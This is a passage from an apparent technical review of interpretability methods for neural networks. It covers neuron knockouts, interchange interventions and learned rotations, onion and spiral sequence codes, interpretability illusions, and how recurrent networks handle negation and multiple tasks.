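Disabling a larger set of units can also do less damage than disabling a smaller one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early transformer, picks the right name to complete a sentence. Attention heads copy information from earlier words, and some of the model's heads have little effect on this task until the main heads for it stop working, when they take over. Disabling the 26 heads known to be involved reduced the model's preference for the right name by about 4.7, but disabling all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. Some of the other 118 heads must therefore have been pushing towards the wrong name once the 26 were disabled,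 so the 4.7 drop doesn't simply measure how much those 26 contribute.

### Single neurons in transformers

Current evidence on single neurons in language models comes mostly from transformers, which compute their neurons' activities afresh at each word and use attention to get information from earlier words. A recurrent network instead passes a hidden state from one word to the next. A transformer neuron can detect or promote something, but it does not hold a memory by feeding back into itself.

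In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons work as well as sparse autoencoder features for tracing how a language model produces an answer. Sparse autoencoders are extra networks that re-express the neurons' activities as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Many researchers had trained them because they assumed that single neurons were too mixed to be useful. The team studied Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, on subject-verb agreement, the same kind of problem that Lakretz and colleagues had used.

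Researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's choice of verb, then kept only the highest-ranked neurons active and fixed the rest at their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and fixing only those 200 at their averages removed nearly all of it. This count includes a neuron once for each word at which it was kept, and the model has about 459,000 neurons at each word.

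Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used each layer's output, after the weights had mixed the neurons' activities together. A circuit built from these outputs needed about 100 times as many components as one built from the activities themselves. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, and the mixed outputs no longer line up with those individual neurons.

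A single neuron sometimes had a large effect. Arora and colleagues asked a model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and scaled the activity of one neuron that seemed to promote capitals. In most cases they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for small groups of neurons without choosing a task first. They used ten million pieces of text to look for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that were often important together, then tested the groups on new text. One group has six neurons in six different layers. After the word "an", it promotes words that begin with a vowel.

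The researchers measured how far each intervention shifted the model's next-word probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. Removing the six neurons gave a median shift of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. When they instead removed nearly all of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers, keeping only these six and four others that ranked among the most important for more than a fifth of the texts, the median shift was just 0.053.

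So the group is necessary and nearly sufficient within its layers. Removing any one of its six neurons did almost no damage, but removing several at once substantially disrupted the prediction. Shilov and colleagues compare the group to redundant voting. Another group copies names from earlier in the text. When the researchers removed seven of its neurons, the model could no longer retrieve a file name from the text and continued with a generic word instead.

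These results cover only part of what the model does. Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new texts, and for the contributions of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues think the remaining cases may reflect both limits of their search and computations that do not depend on a few neurons.

Even a small circuit can include neurons that do several things. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the output weights of individual neurons into separate "channels", each of which promotes a different set of words. Removing one channel reduced the use of its words by 87% to 90%, while words from the neuron's other channels became 14% to 24% more common. Removing the whole neuron would have removed the effects of all its channels at once.

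### Recurrent language models after the LSTM

Recurrent language models have returned in the form of state-space models such as the Mamba family. Mamba carries a fixed-size state from word to word, and a gate controls how strongly each new word overwrites it, much like the update gate in a GRU. What should count as a unit is less clear in these models. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, argue that Mamba lacks the explicit neurons found in transformers, and work with directions of activity instead. They tested 768 directions by setting them to zero and kept 668. Removing some of those 668 changed accuracy by two points or less, so 668 is not a count of necessary directions.

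Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, defined a unit as the part of the state controlled by one gate. This is a single channel in Mamba-1 and a group of channels, called a head, in Mamba-2. In both versions, some gates open especially wide at boundaries, such as the start of a text or a new line. Jiang and Zhang silenced the units whose gates responded specifically to the start of a text and measured the damage in nats. An increase of one nat means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token, a word or piece of a word, typically falls by a factor of 2.7.

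In Mamba-1 the readable units did matter. In the smallest model, silencing them raised the error just after the start of a text by 3.76 nats more than silencing the same number of random channels, a further 43-fold drop in probability. In Mamba-2 the picture was less simple. Jiang and Zhang compared the 254 specialist heads in the largest model with a second set of 254, chosen for their high activation. The two sets had only 13 heads in common. The table shows the extra error compared with silencing random heads:

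| Heads silenced | Just after the start | At new lines |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Most active | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Specialists without the 13 shared heads | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Most active without the 13 shared heads | −0.16 | 1.68 |

Jiang and Zhang conclude that neither set is the only part of the model that does this work. The evidence is strongest for new lines, where both sets still have an effect without the 13 heads they share. Just after the start of a text, the most active set has no effect without those 13 heads, so most of its 254 heads add little.

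The gate signal that identified the specialist heads had little to do with their importance. Altering that signal changed the error by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the output of the same heads raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

Silencing the specialists also stopped the largest Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models from retrieving one item from a text of 1,024 tokens. Both models succeeded in all 30 trials when intact and in none with their specialists silenced. In Mamba-2, silencing other heads with similarly strong gate signals did not impair retrieval. In Mamba-1, however, silencing a comparable set of other channels also reduced the score to zero, so retrieval also depended on channels that the researchers had not classed as specialists.

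## Replacing distributed variables to test what they encode

An interchange intervention tests what value certain units hold, whereas a knockout can show only that the network needs them. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies part of one hidden state into the other, and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. The copied part can be one unit, several units, or a direction across all of them, so the method also works on distributed codes.

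### Swapping one bit of a two-bit memory

Suppose a network remembers two bits, a and b, and the hypothesis is that unit 1 holds a and nothing else. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on a "base" input that leaves a = +1 and b = +1 in memory.
2. Run it on a "source" input that leaves a = −1 and b = −1.
3. In the base run's hidden state, replace unit 1's activity with its activity from the source run.
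4. Let the network continue from there and read its outputs. The hypothesis predicts the source's a and the base's b, so −1 and +1.

If unit 1 holds a and unit 2 holds b, swapping unit 1 changes the base state from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), and the prediction is right. The prediction fails for the mixed code, in which unit 1 holds (a + b)/2 and unit 2 holds (a − b)/2. The base state is then (1, 0) and the source state is (−1, 0), so swapping unit 1 turns the base state into the source state and flips both bits. Of the 16 possible pairs of base and source, the swap gives the predicted outputs in only the four where both runs hold the same bits, so the swap changes nothing.

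The experimenter can still swap a by changing coordinates first. The sum of the two activities is a and their difference is b, so the base state is (1, 1) in the new coordinates and the source state is (−1, −1). Replacing the base state's first coordinate with the source's gives (−1, 1), which corresponds to unit activities of 0 and −1. The outputs are now −1 and +1, as predicted. Interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short, is the proportion of swaps that give the predicted output.

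A decoder that recovers a bit from some units shows that the information is present there, but the network may not use it. A successful swap shows that changing those units changes what the network does. In the lopsided hundred-unit memory, where only unit 1 feeds back, a decoder can read the bit from any unit, but the memory flips only if unit 1 is swapped. If all hundred units contribute equally, swapping 49 of them leaves the bit unchanged and swapping 51 flips it.

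### Learning the right coordinates

Nobody knows the right coordinates for a trained network in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns them. The method multiplies the base and source hidden states by a learned rotation R, which turns the axes without changing lengths or angles. It then replaces a block of entries in the rotated base state with the same entries from the rotated source state, and rotates the result back.

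To train R, the experimenter writes an algorithm that the network might be using, such as "store a and b separately". The algorithm gives the correct output for every swap. Gradient descent adjusts R until the network's outputs match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. The experimenter then measures swap accuracy on new pairs of inputs. In the original method, the experimenter must also choose the block's size, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that learns it.

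Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a two-unit network that computes "p and q". The inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. The hidden state is the input rotated by 20 degrees, and the network answers "true" if the two activities add up to more than 1.8. The base input (false, true) gives activities of −0.34 and 0.94, and the source input (true, true) gives 0.60 and 1.28. Replacing unit 1's activity in the base with its activity in the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If unit 1 encoded p, the answer would have changed to "true", because q is already true in the base. Rotating both states back by 20 degrees recovers p and q as separate coordinates. Replacing the first coordinate of the base with that of the source, then rotating the result forward again, gives the state for (true, true). Its activities add up to 1.88, so the network answers "true".

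Geiger and colleagues also tested a feed-forward network trained to judge whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or differed in both. A learned rotation gave 100% swap accuracy for an algorithm that computes the two comparisons separately. A language model that judged whether one sentence implied another also reached 100%, for a variable that seemed to encode relations between words, such as "dog" implying "mammal". But the researchers could split this variable into one part for each word. The perfect score did not show that the model had computed the relation at that point, because it might only have stored the two words. The comparisons in the first network could not be split this way.

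### Sequences stored by magnitude

Rotations cannot separate every code. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn at random from a set of 30. While repeating a sequence, each network received its previous output as input. They trained five networks at each of six sizes. Those with 48 units repeated 95% of new sequences perfectly, those with 64 units repeated 97%, and the larger ones made almost no errors.

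At the end of the input, the hidden state has to contain the whole sequence. The researchers first hypothesized that each position has its own block of directions. To test this, they learned a rotation and assigned each rotated direction to one position or to none. If the base is "X d Y c" and the source is "b 4 a 1", replacing the base's blocks for positions 1 and 3 with the source's should make the network produce "b d a c". The second hypothesis was that each block holds a pair of neighbouring symbols, and the third was that the size of a symbol's contribution marks its position.

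| Units | Block per position | Block per pair | Position by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The networks' update gates help explain these results. In a GRU with 1,024 units, the gates of individual units close sharply at different positions in the sequence, so different units retain information about different positions, much as in Hewitt and colleagues' binary code for nested brackets. The swaps alone could not have shown this, because a learned rotation can find a block whether or not it lines up with individual units.

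In a GRU with 64 units, all the gates close gradually and together, so each new symbol enters the hidden state at a smaller scale than the one before. A single number can store three bits in much the same way:

x = b₁ + 0.4b₂ + 0.16b₃

For the bits +1, −1, +1, x is 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76. The sign of x gives the first bit, because the other two terms are too small to change it. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, whose sign gives the second bit, and adding 0.4 leaves 0.16, whose sign gives the third. All three bits lie along one axis, so no rotation can give them separate coordinates. An experimenter can still change the second bit from −1 to +1 by adding 0.8, twice that bit's scale of 0.4.

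The small GRUs do this with symbols instead of bits. Each symbol has a direction in the hidden-state space, and its position sets how far along that direction it moves the state. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the largest layer to reach the next. Its own output, fed back as input, tells it which symbol to remove. To test the idea, the researchers replaced one symbol with another at position j:

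h_new = h + s_j × (e_new − e_old)

Here e_new and e_old are learned vectors for the two symbols, and s_j is a learned scale for each unit, mainly a term that shrinks by a constant factor at each position. The researchers show that this edit is equivalent to an interchange intervention in suitable nonlinear coordinates, although it doesn't copy activity from a source run. Without the learned decay, accuracy fell to 21%.

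For 64 units, the edit has 2,176 adjustable numbers (30 symbol vectors and four scaling vectors), while a rotation has 2,016, plus the choices that assign directions to positions. The edit's success is therefore not simply due to greater flexibility.

A linear decoder and a small feed-forward network also failed to read the whole sequence at once from the hidden state of the 64-unit networks, but a decoder that removed each symbol before reading the next was 98% accurate. So a failure to decode a variable, even with a nonlinear decoder, does not show that the network lacks it.

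Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks encode position by magnitude because they lack room for a separate direction for each combination of symbol and position. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, but a magnitude code needs only 30 directions. Lack of room cannot be the whole explanation, because GRUs of the same small sizes that did not receive their own outputs during the repetition stored the positions in separate blocks. Without that feedback, a network has no easy way to remove each symbol from its state after producing it.

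At 1,024 units, both the block swap and the magnitude edit work. The researchers suggest that the large network's gates also close in sequence, so a different decay rate for each unit can approximate the gates. A high score for one description of a code therefore doesn't rule out another.

Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, studied a less artificial version of the task. Their LSTM, with 128 units in its encoder and 128 in its decoder, had learned to repeat 30,000 English words, which it received as sequences of speech sounds. The contribution of each sound shrank with its position, as in an onion code, but its direction also turned. The researchers called this a spiral code and compared ways of replacing one sound:

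| Method | Result is an invented word | Result is a real word |
|---|---|---|
| Separate block per position | 0.000 | 0.102 |
| Separate block per two positions | 0.173 | 0.227 |
| Onion | 0.631 | 0.901 |
| Spiral | 0.723 | 0.927 |

The spiral helps most from the fourth sound on, where the magnitudes are too similar to distinguish positions well. It also uses fewer parameters than the onion formula. Edits were more successful when they produced a plausible English word. For invented words, accuracy rose from 0.722 to 0.866 when Momeni and colleagues excluded those with three-sound sequences that never occurred in training. These results come from one trained network, so other networks may not rotate the directions in the same way.

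It is less clear how common nonlinear codes are in larger models. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet shown that a pretrained large language model computes with a nonlinearly coded variable.

### How recurrent networks count

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) used swaps to study counting in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. A network received between 1 and 20 "demonstration" items, then a trigger, and had to produce the same number of "response" items and stop. Training left out the numbers 4, 9, 14 and 17. The data did not label any quantity as a number.

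One possible algorithm keeps a single count, which goes up during the demonstration and down during the response, and a second variable for the current phase. If the base run has seen five items and the source run two, replacing the base run's count with the source run's just before the trigger should make the network respond twice instead of five times. Another possible algorithm keeps two counts that both go up, and stops when they are equal. For GRUs and LSTMs that saw different symbols in the two phases, swaps found with a rotation matched the single-count algorithm better than the two-count one.

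The count was distributed across units. In an LSTM with 20 units, two units closely tracked the count, but swapping both gave a swap accuracy of only 0.399, and the errors had no clear pattern. Swapping the value along a single learned direction through all 20 units gave 0.826. Someone relying on correlations would probably have concluded that those two units stored the count.

The count was also less exact than a variable in a computer program. Swaps failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart. Grant and colleagues note that both the network and the learned rotation were trained more on small numbers, which may explain part of this. Wider GRUs had higher swap accuracy, perhaps because the directions for different variables are more likely to be perpendicular in a larger space.

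Perpendicular directions matter because a rotation reads and writes a variable along the same direction. In the earlier example, where two units store a along (1, 0) and b along (1, 1), the direction (1, −1) reads a correctly. But a swap that flips a along that direction also changes b, setting it to 0 half the time. A general linear map avoids this by reading a along (1, −1) and writing it along (1, 0).

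This extra freedom made a large difference in one case that Grant and colleagues tested. When the demonstration and response used the same symbol, rotations gave fairly low swap accuracy in GRUs for the algorithm with a single count, while general linear maps reached more than 95%. But the linear maps did equally well for the algorithm with two counts. The single count is the difference between those two counts, so a linear map can convert one description into the other. The maps fit a third algorithm less well, reaching 72.2% in GRUs trained with different symbols and 89.4% in those trained with one symbol. The researchers concluded only that an experimenter could recover and control a single count in the one-symbol GRUs, not that the GRUs used one.

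Small transformers solved the task by adding up the earlier items again at each step, counting demonstration items as +1 and responses as −1, rather than keeping a running count. Grant and colleagues replaced the whole hidden state after the first of two layers with one from another sequence, and in 96.4% of tests the model continued as it would have without the replacement. In a recurrent network, the same replacement would overwrite all the information the network had stored about earlier items. In a transformer, a running total could advance by only one item per attention layer, so two layers are too few to count to 20 this way.

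### Swaps that work through a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that a swap can change the output correctly without finding the variable the network uses. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies a number x to its output. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

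Only unit 3 carries x to the output. Unit 1 also holds x, but it is disconnected because its readout weight is zero. Unit 2 has a large readout weight, but it is dormant because its activity is 0 for every input.

Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5. Swapping along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This exactly matches the source's output, although unit 3 has not changed. The swap works because it uses the information about the source in unit 1 to change unit 2, which affects the output.

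Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in GPT-2, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. A learned direction in one layer of neurons seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed very little to the task. They called such cases interpretability illusions. They also found a direction in the residual stream, the channel that carries information between a transformer's layers, and further experiments confirmed that this direction faithfully represented the order.

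*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objected to the test for illusions. That test removes the readout-null part of a direction, repeats the swap with the remainder, and classifies the direction as illusory if the effect is much smaller. But in the three-unit network, this also rejects unit 3, whose direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a null part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping only the remainder changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. Real codes often lie partly in readout-null directions, because inputs can move the hidden state in directions that later weights map to zero.

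Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. In the layers of neurons, the learned directions produced the predicted name in at most 4.2% of swaps, although the model was right 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the original name, which can shrink without changing any answer. If the probability of that name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the preference disappears, but the model still chooses the same name. In the residual stream, Wu and colleagues reached a swap accuracy of about 70%, so both groups found the name order there and disagreed mainly about how to interpret the weak effects elsewhere.

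The reply does not solve the problem in the three-unit network, where the misleading swap works every time, but a further intervention can expose the problem. If the experimenter holds unit 2 at 0, its value on every normal input, the misleading swap leaves the output at 1, while swapping unit 3 still changes the output to 5. This check is easy with three units but harder when a dormant direction spans thousands of units.

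More flexible maps make the problem worse. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features so that they imitate a variable. In one test, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Restricting the search to rotations reduces the risk, but on some tasks this restricted search finds no meaningful variable.

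### Maps without limits

Some codes need a nonlinear map before a variable can be swapped. In the code that stores a in one unit and ab in another, suppose the base has a = +1 and b = +1, and the source has a = −1 and b = +1. Copying the second unit's activity from the source into the base changes b to −1, although b was +1 in both runs. No linear map can swap b correctly in this code, but an experimenter can do so by using the product of the two activities, which equals b, as a coordinate.

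If the network has the plain code, with a in unit 1 and b in unit 2, an algorithm that stores a and b passes every swap without any change of coordinates. But if we use the same product as a coordinate, an algorithm that stores a and ab also passes every swap, so the test no longer distinguishes a network that stores b from one that stores whether the two bits match.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If the map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it perfectly, under four further assumptions:

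- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states.
- Every output is reachable from some hidden state at each layer.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

Since each input has its own hidden state, the map can act as a lookup table. It can label each state with the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input, and send each swapped combination of values to a state that gives the right output. This can work even if the network computes none of those variables.

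An attractor memory nearly violates the second assumption. Many different pulse histories lead to nearly the same hidden state, so once the network has settled, that state contains little information besides the stored bits. A map could still fail to distinguish b from ab, but it could hardly recover how long ago the last pulse arrived.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that such maps can be learned in practice. On the task with two comparisons, rotations gave much lower swap accuracy in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer. Nonlinear maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. On the task with two names, they were almost perfect for untrained language models of every size tested. They also worked, though less well, on two small trained models that could not do the task. In those cases,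 the map must have supplied much of the computation that the experimenter hoped to find in the network.

### Restricting the map

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it works on inputs outside its training data. In the experiment with names, swap accuracy was low when the test used names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new examples made from familiar names had not exposed this failure. Wu and colleagues made a similar criticism of an experiment on factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, so it shows little about how the model recalls facts in general.

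Limits on the form of the map also make a successful swap more informative. If the experimenter can exchange only whole units, success is evidence that the variables occupy separate sets of units. Success with a rotation is evidence that they lie along perpendicular directions, and success with the onion formula is evidence that position affects scale in a particular way. Each of these tests can fail, as the rotations did on the small GRUs. Untrained networks are a useful control, because a very flexible map that also succeeds on one provides almost no evidence about what training did. It also helps to test rival algorithms, as Grant and colleagues did when they found that their linear maps fitted two.

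Even perfect agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in the network a variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) distinguishes such agreement from a stricter condition, that each of the algorithm's variables has its own non-overlapping block of the network's variables. After a change of coordinates, those blocks may be directions instead of units, so a claim that a bit is in unit 17 needs a test in the original units.

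Sutter and colleagues found no general rule for how complex a map should be, and recommend deciding case by case. They suggest linear maps when there is reason to expect a linear code. Other evidence can justify a different choice. For example, before Csordás and colleagues fitted a map based on magnitudes, they had seen the gates of the small GRUs close gradually and together, which gave them reason to expect that code.

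## The same state under different words, rules and tasks

A swap or a knockout shows what some activity does on the inputs the experimenter tried. On other inputs the same activity may do something else. If one part of the activity stays the same but has a different effect, and random noise is not the cause, the difference must come from one of three places:

- The rest of the hidden state. In the code that stores a in one unit and ab in another, the first unit's sign decides whether the second matches b or is its opposite.
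- The current input. Without input, the one-unit memory with a self-connection of 2 moves from −0.5 to −0.96, but a constant input of 0.55 takes it from −0.5 to about +0.99.
- The weights. An activity of 0.8 raises an output whose readout weight is +1 and lowers one whose readout weight is −1.

To interpret one unit or direction, a researcher has to consider the input, the weights and the rest of the hidden state. If they record every unit, only the input and the weights are left to consider. In practice, these three factors are hard to vary separately, because a new input soon changes the hidden state too.

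### How "not" changes the next word

The word "bad" usually makes a review more negative, but "not bad" makes it more positive. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) examines how a GRU trained to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative handles such phrases. Earlier work had found that similar networks keep a running total of sentiment on a line attractor, a line of hidden states that barely move without input. Positive words push the state one way along the line and negative words the other, and the readout gives its position.

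Shuffling the words of each review lowered the network's accuracy by about four percentage points, to near that of a "bag-of-words" model, which just adds up a fixed amount for each word. This drop shows that the network also uses the order of the words.

A system with two numbers shows how a network could do better. Let s be the running total and let m be 0 normally and 1 after "not". A word of value v changes the total to

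s + (1 − 2m)v

If s is 3, the word "good" (value +1) changes s to 4 when m is 0 and to 2 when m is 1, so an observer who knew only s could not predict the new value.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo first tested this idea in an artificial language. Its ordinary words had values from −2 to 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the values of the next four. A GRU learned to output the running total for random sequences of 50 words. It formed a line attractor, and the two modifiers pushed the state off the line instead of along it. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not", matching the number of words each one modified.

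To measure such effects in a real network, the researchers used the input Jacobian, a table of how strongly each unit's next activity depends on each input. The input has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, equal to 1 for the current word and 0 for the others. The column for "good" therefore estimates how "good" would move the hidden state. In a linear network this table is always the same. In a GRU it changes with the hidden state, so the researchers could compare the table at a state h* on the line with the table at the state h_mod just after a modifier. They called the resulting change in a word's effect on the output a barcode:

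barcode(x) = w · (J(h_mod) − J(h*)) x

Here x is the word that follows the modifier, J is the input Jacobian and w holds the readout weights. With the rules of the artificial language, the ideal values are:

| Next word | Effect on its own | Effect after "not" | Barcode of "not" | Effect after "extremely" | Barcode of "extremely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | +1 | −1 | −2 | +2 | +1 |
| bad | −1 | +1 | +2 | −2 | −1 |

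In the network trained on Yelp reviews, the researchers calculated barcodes using 100 positive and 100 negative words. The barcode of "the" was close to zero throughout. "Extremely" strengthened both kinds of word, while "not" made positive words more negative and negative words more positive.

Nobody had labelled the modifiers for the network, so the researchers looked for them by measuring how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian. Most words had very little effect. Those with the largest effect included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and less obvious words such as "zero", "two" and "poisoning". "Zero" makes sense in a review because it changes the meaning of "stars".

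### Why the usual plot misses the modifiers

The researchers collected the hidden states that followed modifier words and removed the component along the line attractor. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the remaining variance. Words like "extremely" pushed the state towards one side of the plane formed by these directions, and words like "not" pushed it towards the other. The effect faded with a time constant of about 2.6 words along one direction and 4.3 along the other.

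These movements are small and rare, so they add little variance and do not show up in a plot of the two directions in which the network's activity varies most. Suppose that the position on the line has a standard deviation of 2, and that the state is one unit off the line for one step in twenty. The variance along the line is 4, while the variance off the line is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. The modifier direction accounts for roughly 1% of the total variance, even though it can reverse the effect of the next word.

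Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested whether the network needed the main modifier directions by removing the hidden state's component along them at every step. The network still added up ordinary positive and negative words but no longer responded properly to "not" and "extremely". Accuracy fell about as much as it had when they shuffled the words. Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect.

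A bag-of-words model's accuracy on the Yelp reviews rose from 93.57% to 95.63% when the researchers added modifiers whose effects fade over time and gave extra weight to words at the start and end of a review. The GRU, which also gives those words extra weight, reached 95.84%. Its initial state lies off the line in a position that acts like "extremely", so it strengthens the effect of the first few words.

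The extra weight at the end comes from a different mechanism. Each word's effect on the output starts out larger than its lasting effect and shrinks to that level over about 50 steps. The same output can therefore reflect a strong running total, or a weaker one just after an emotional word.

In this network, the position on the line represents the sentiment so far, even right after the word "not". How the next word will change that position depends on the rest of the hidden state. LSTMs worked in much the same way. A plain recurrent network did not learn to use modifiers. The researchers suspect that it was too hard to train, since a plain network could in principle use the same mechanism.

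### One ring for two rules

A change of task can alter what a remembered position stands for. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on up to 15 tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals. Each network receives a stimulus direction on a circle, a "fixation" signal that means it should wait, and a rule input that identifies the current task. The rule input has one entry per task and stays on for the whole trial.

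In one task, MemoryPro, the network sees a direction, waits after the stimulus disappears, and then responds in the same direction. In MemoryAnti it has to respond in the opposite direction. A network trained on both tasks kept the memory on a ring attractor, which is a line attractor whose ends join up. Both tasks used the same ring, and the position on it matched the coming response:

| Task | Stimulus | Position on the ring | Response |
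|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryPro | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| MemoryAnti | 180° | 0° | 0° |
| MemoryPro | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| MemoryAnti | 0° | 180° | 180° |

Each position on the ring therefore corresponds to opposite stimuli in the two tasks. An observer who learned to read the stimulus from the ring during MemoryPro would be wrong by 180 degrees on every MemoryAnti trial. In a network trained only on MemoryPro, nobody could tell from the position whether the ring stored the stimulus or the response, because the two are always equal in that task.

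The network applies the rule while the stimulus is still on, so if the rule requires reversing the direction, it has done so by the time the stimulus disappears. For a given stimulus, the network has two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. Changing the rule moves the unstable point, so the state ends up at a different stable point in each task.

The hidden states in the two tasks are not exactly the same, however, because the rule input acts on the units throughout the trial and shifts the ring slightly. To test whether the two rings were versions of the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues changed the rule input from one task to the other in 20 steps and searched for fixed points at each step. The ring moved smoothly and never disappeared. The tasks share the position around the ring, but the hidden state can still differ with the rule along other directions.

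The researchers acknowledge that if the fixed points change abruptly along the straight path between two inputs, they might still change smoothly along another path. A smooth change is therefore stronger evidence that two tasks share a mechanism than an abrupt change is that they do not.

### Turning a memory into a response

During the delay, the network must remember the direction without responding. The ring then lies in readout-null directions, so moving around it does not change the response outputs. When the fixation signal turns off, the ring rotates into the directions that the outputs read. A simplified ring with four coordinates shows how this works. For a remembered direction φ, let the state be

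(cos β cos φ, cos β sin φ, sin β cos φ, sin β sin φ)

and let the two outputs read the last two coordinates. When β is 0, both outputs are zero for every φ. At 30 degrees, the outputs point in the direction φ at half strength, and at 90 degrees they do so at full strength. The memory φ is the same throughout, and the input decides whether it affects the response by changing β.

Driscoll and colleagues found a ring in the trained networks at every value between the input for waiting and the input for responding. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) reports the same rotation in a separate network trained on the 15 tasks.

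The input alone does not determine what the network is doing. The network receives the same inputs before the stimulus as in the memory period, so its fixed points must also be the same. They include the ring and a single point at its centre. The network rests at the centre before the stimulus and on the ring afterwards.

### Which units the tasks share

To find out which units took part in each computation, Driscoll and colleagues measured how much each unit's activity varied with the stimulus in every period of all 15 tasks. Units fell into clusters that were active in periods with similar demands, such as remembering a direction or preparing an opposite response. In networks whose activity could not be negative, many units varied in only a few kinds of period. Tanh networks had similar clusters, but these did not correspond to individual units. This fits the theory that non-negative activity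 favours keeping variables in separate units.

The researchers then knocked out whole clusters in a network of 128 non-negative units. The effects depended on which computation the cluster supported:

| Cluster knocked out | Disrupted | Largely unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed response | The ring's rotation when a response is due | The stimulus period of the same tasks |
| Opposite response | MemoryAnti | MemoryPro |
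| First stimulus channel | Comparing stimuli on the first channel | Comparing stimuli on the second channel |
| Memory for categories | Judging whether two directions match by category | Remembering a continuous direction |
| Memory for directions | Remembering a continuous direction | Judging whether two directions match by category |

The boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary. Driscoll and colleagues had to choose a cut-off for how similar the units in a cluster should be, and they knocked out two neighbouring clusters together for each of the two kinds of memory.

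Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, still reused the same fixed points for related tasks, so a shortage of units does not seem to explain the sharing. Sharing also helped with learning. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks on other tasks, froze all the existing weights and then trained only the input weights for a new MemoryAnti rule. In a 256-unit network, this means training 256 weights while the 65,536 recurrent weights stay fixed. Networks that had already learned one task requiring memory and another requiring an opposite response learned MemoryAnti quickly. Networks without earlier practice at opposite responses learned it more slowly and less reliably.

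### When the weights change too

A rule can also act through the recurrent weights. Shan, Minni and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, built a network in which a second system estimates the current stage of the task, such as seeing a stimulus or holding a memory. Each stage z has its own low-rank set of weights W_z, and the network combines them according to the estimated probability p_t(z) of each stage:

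W_t = sum over z of p_t(z) W_z

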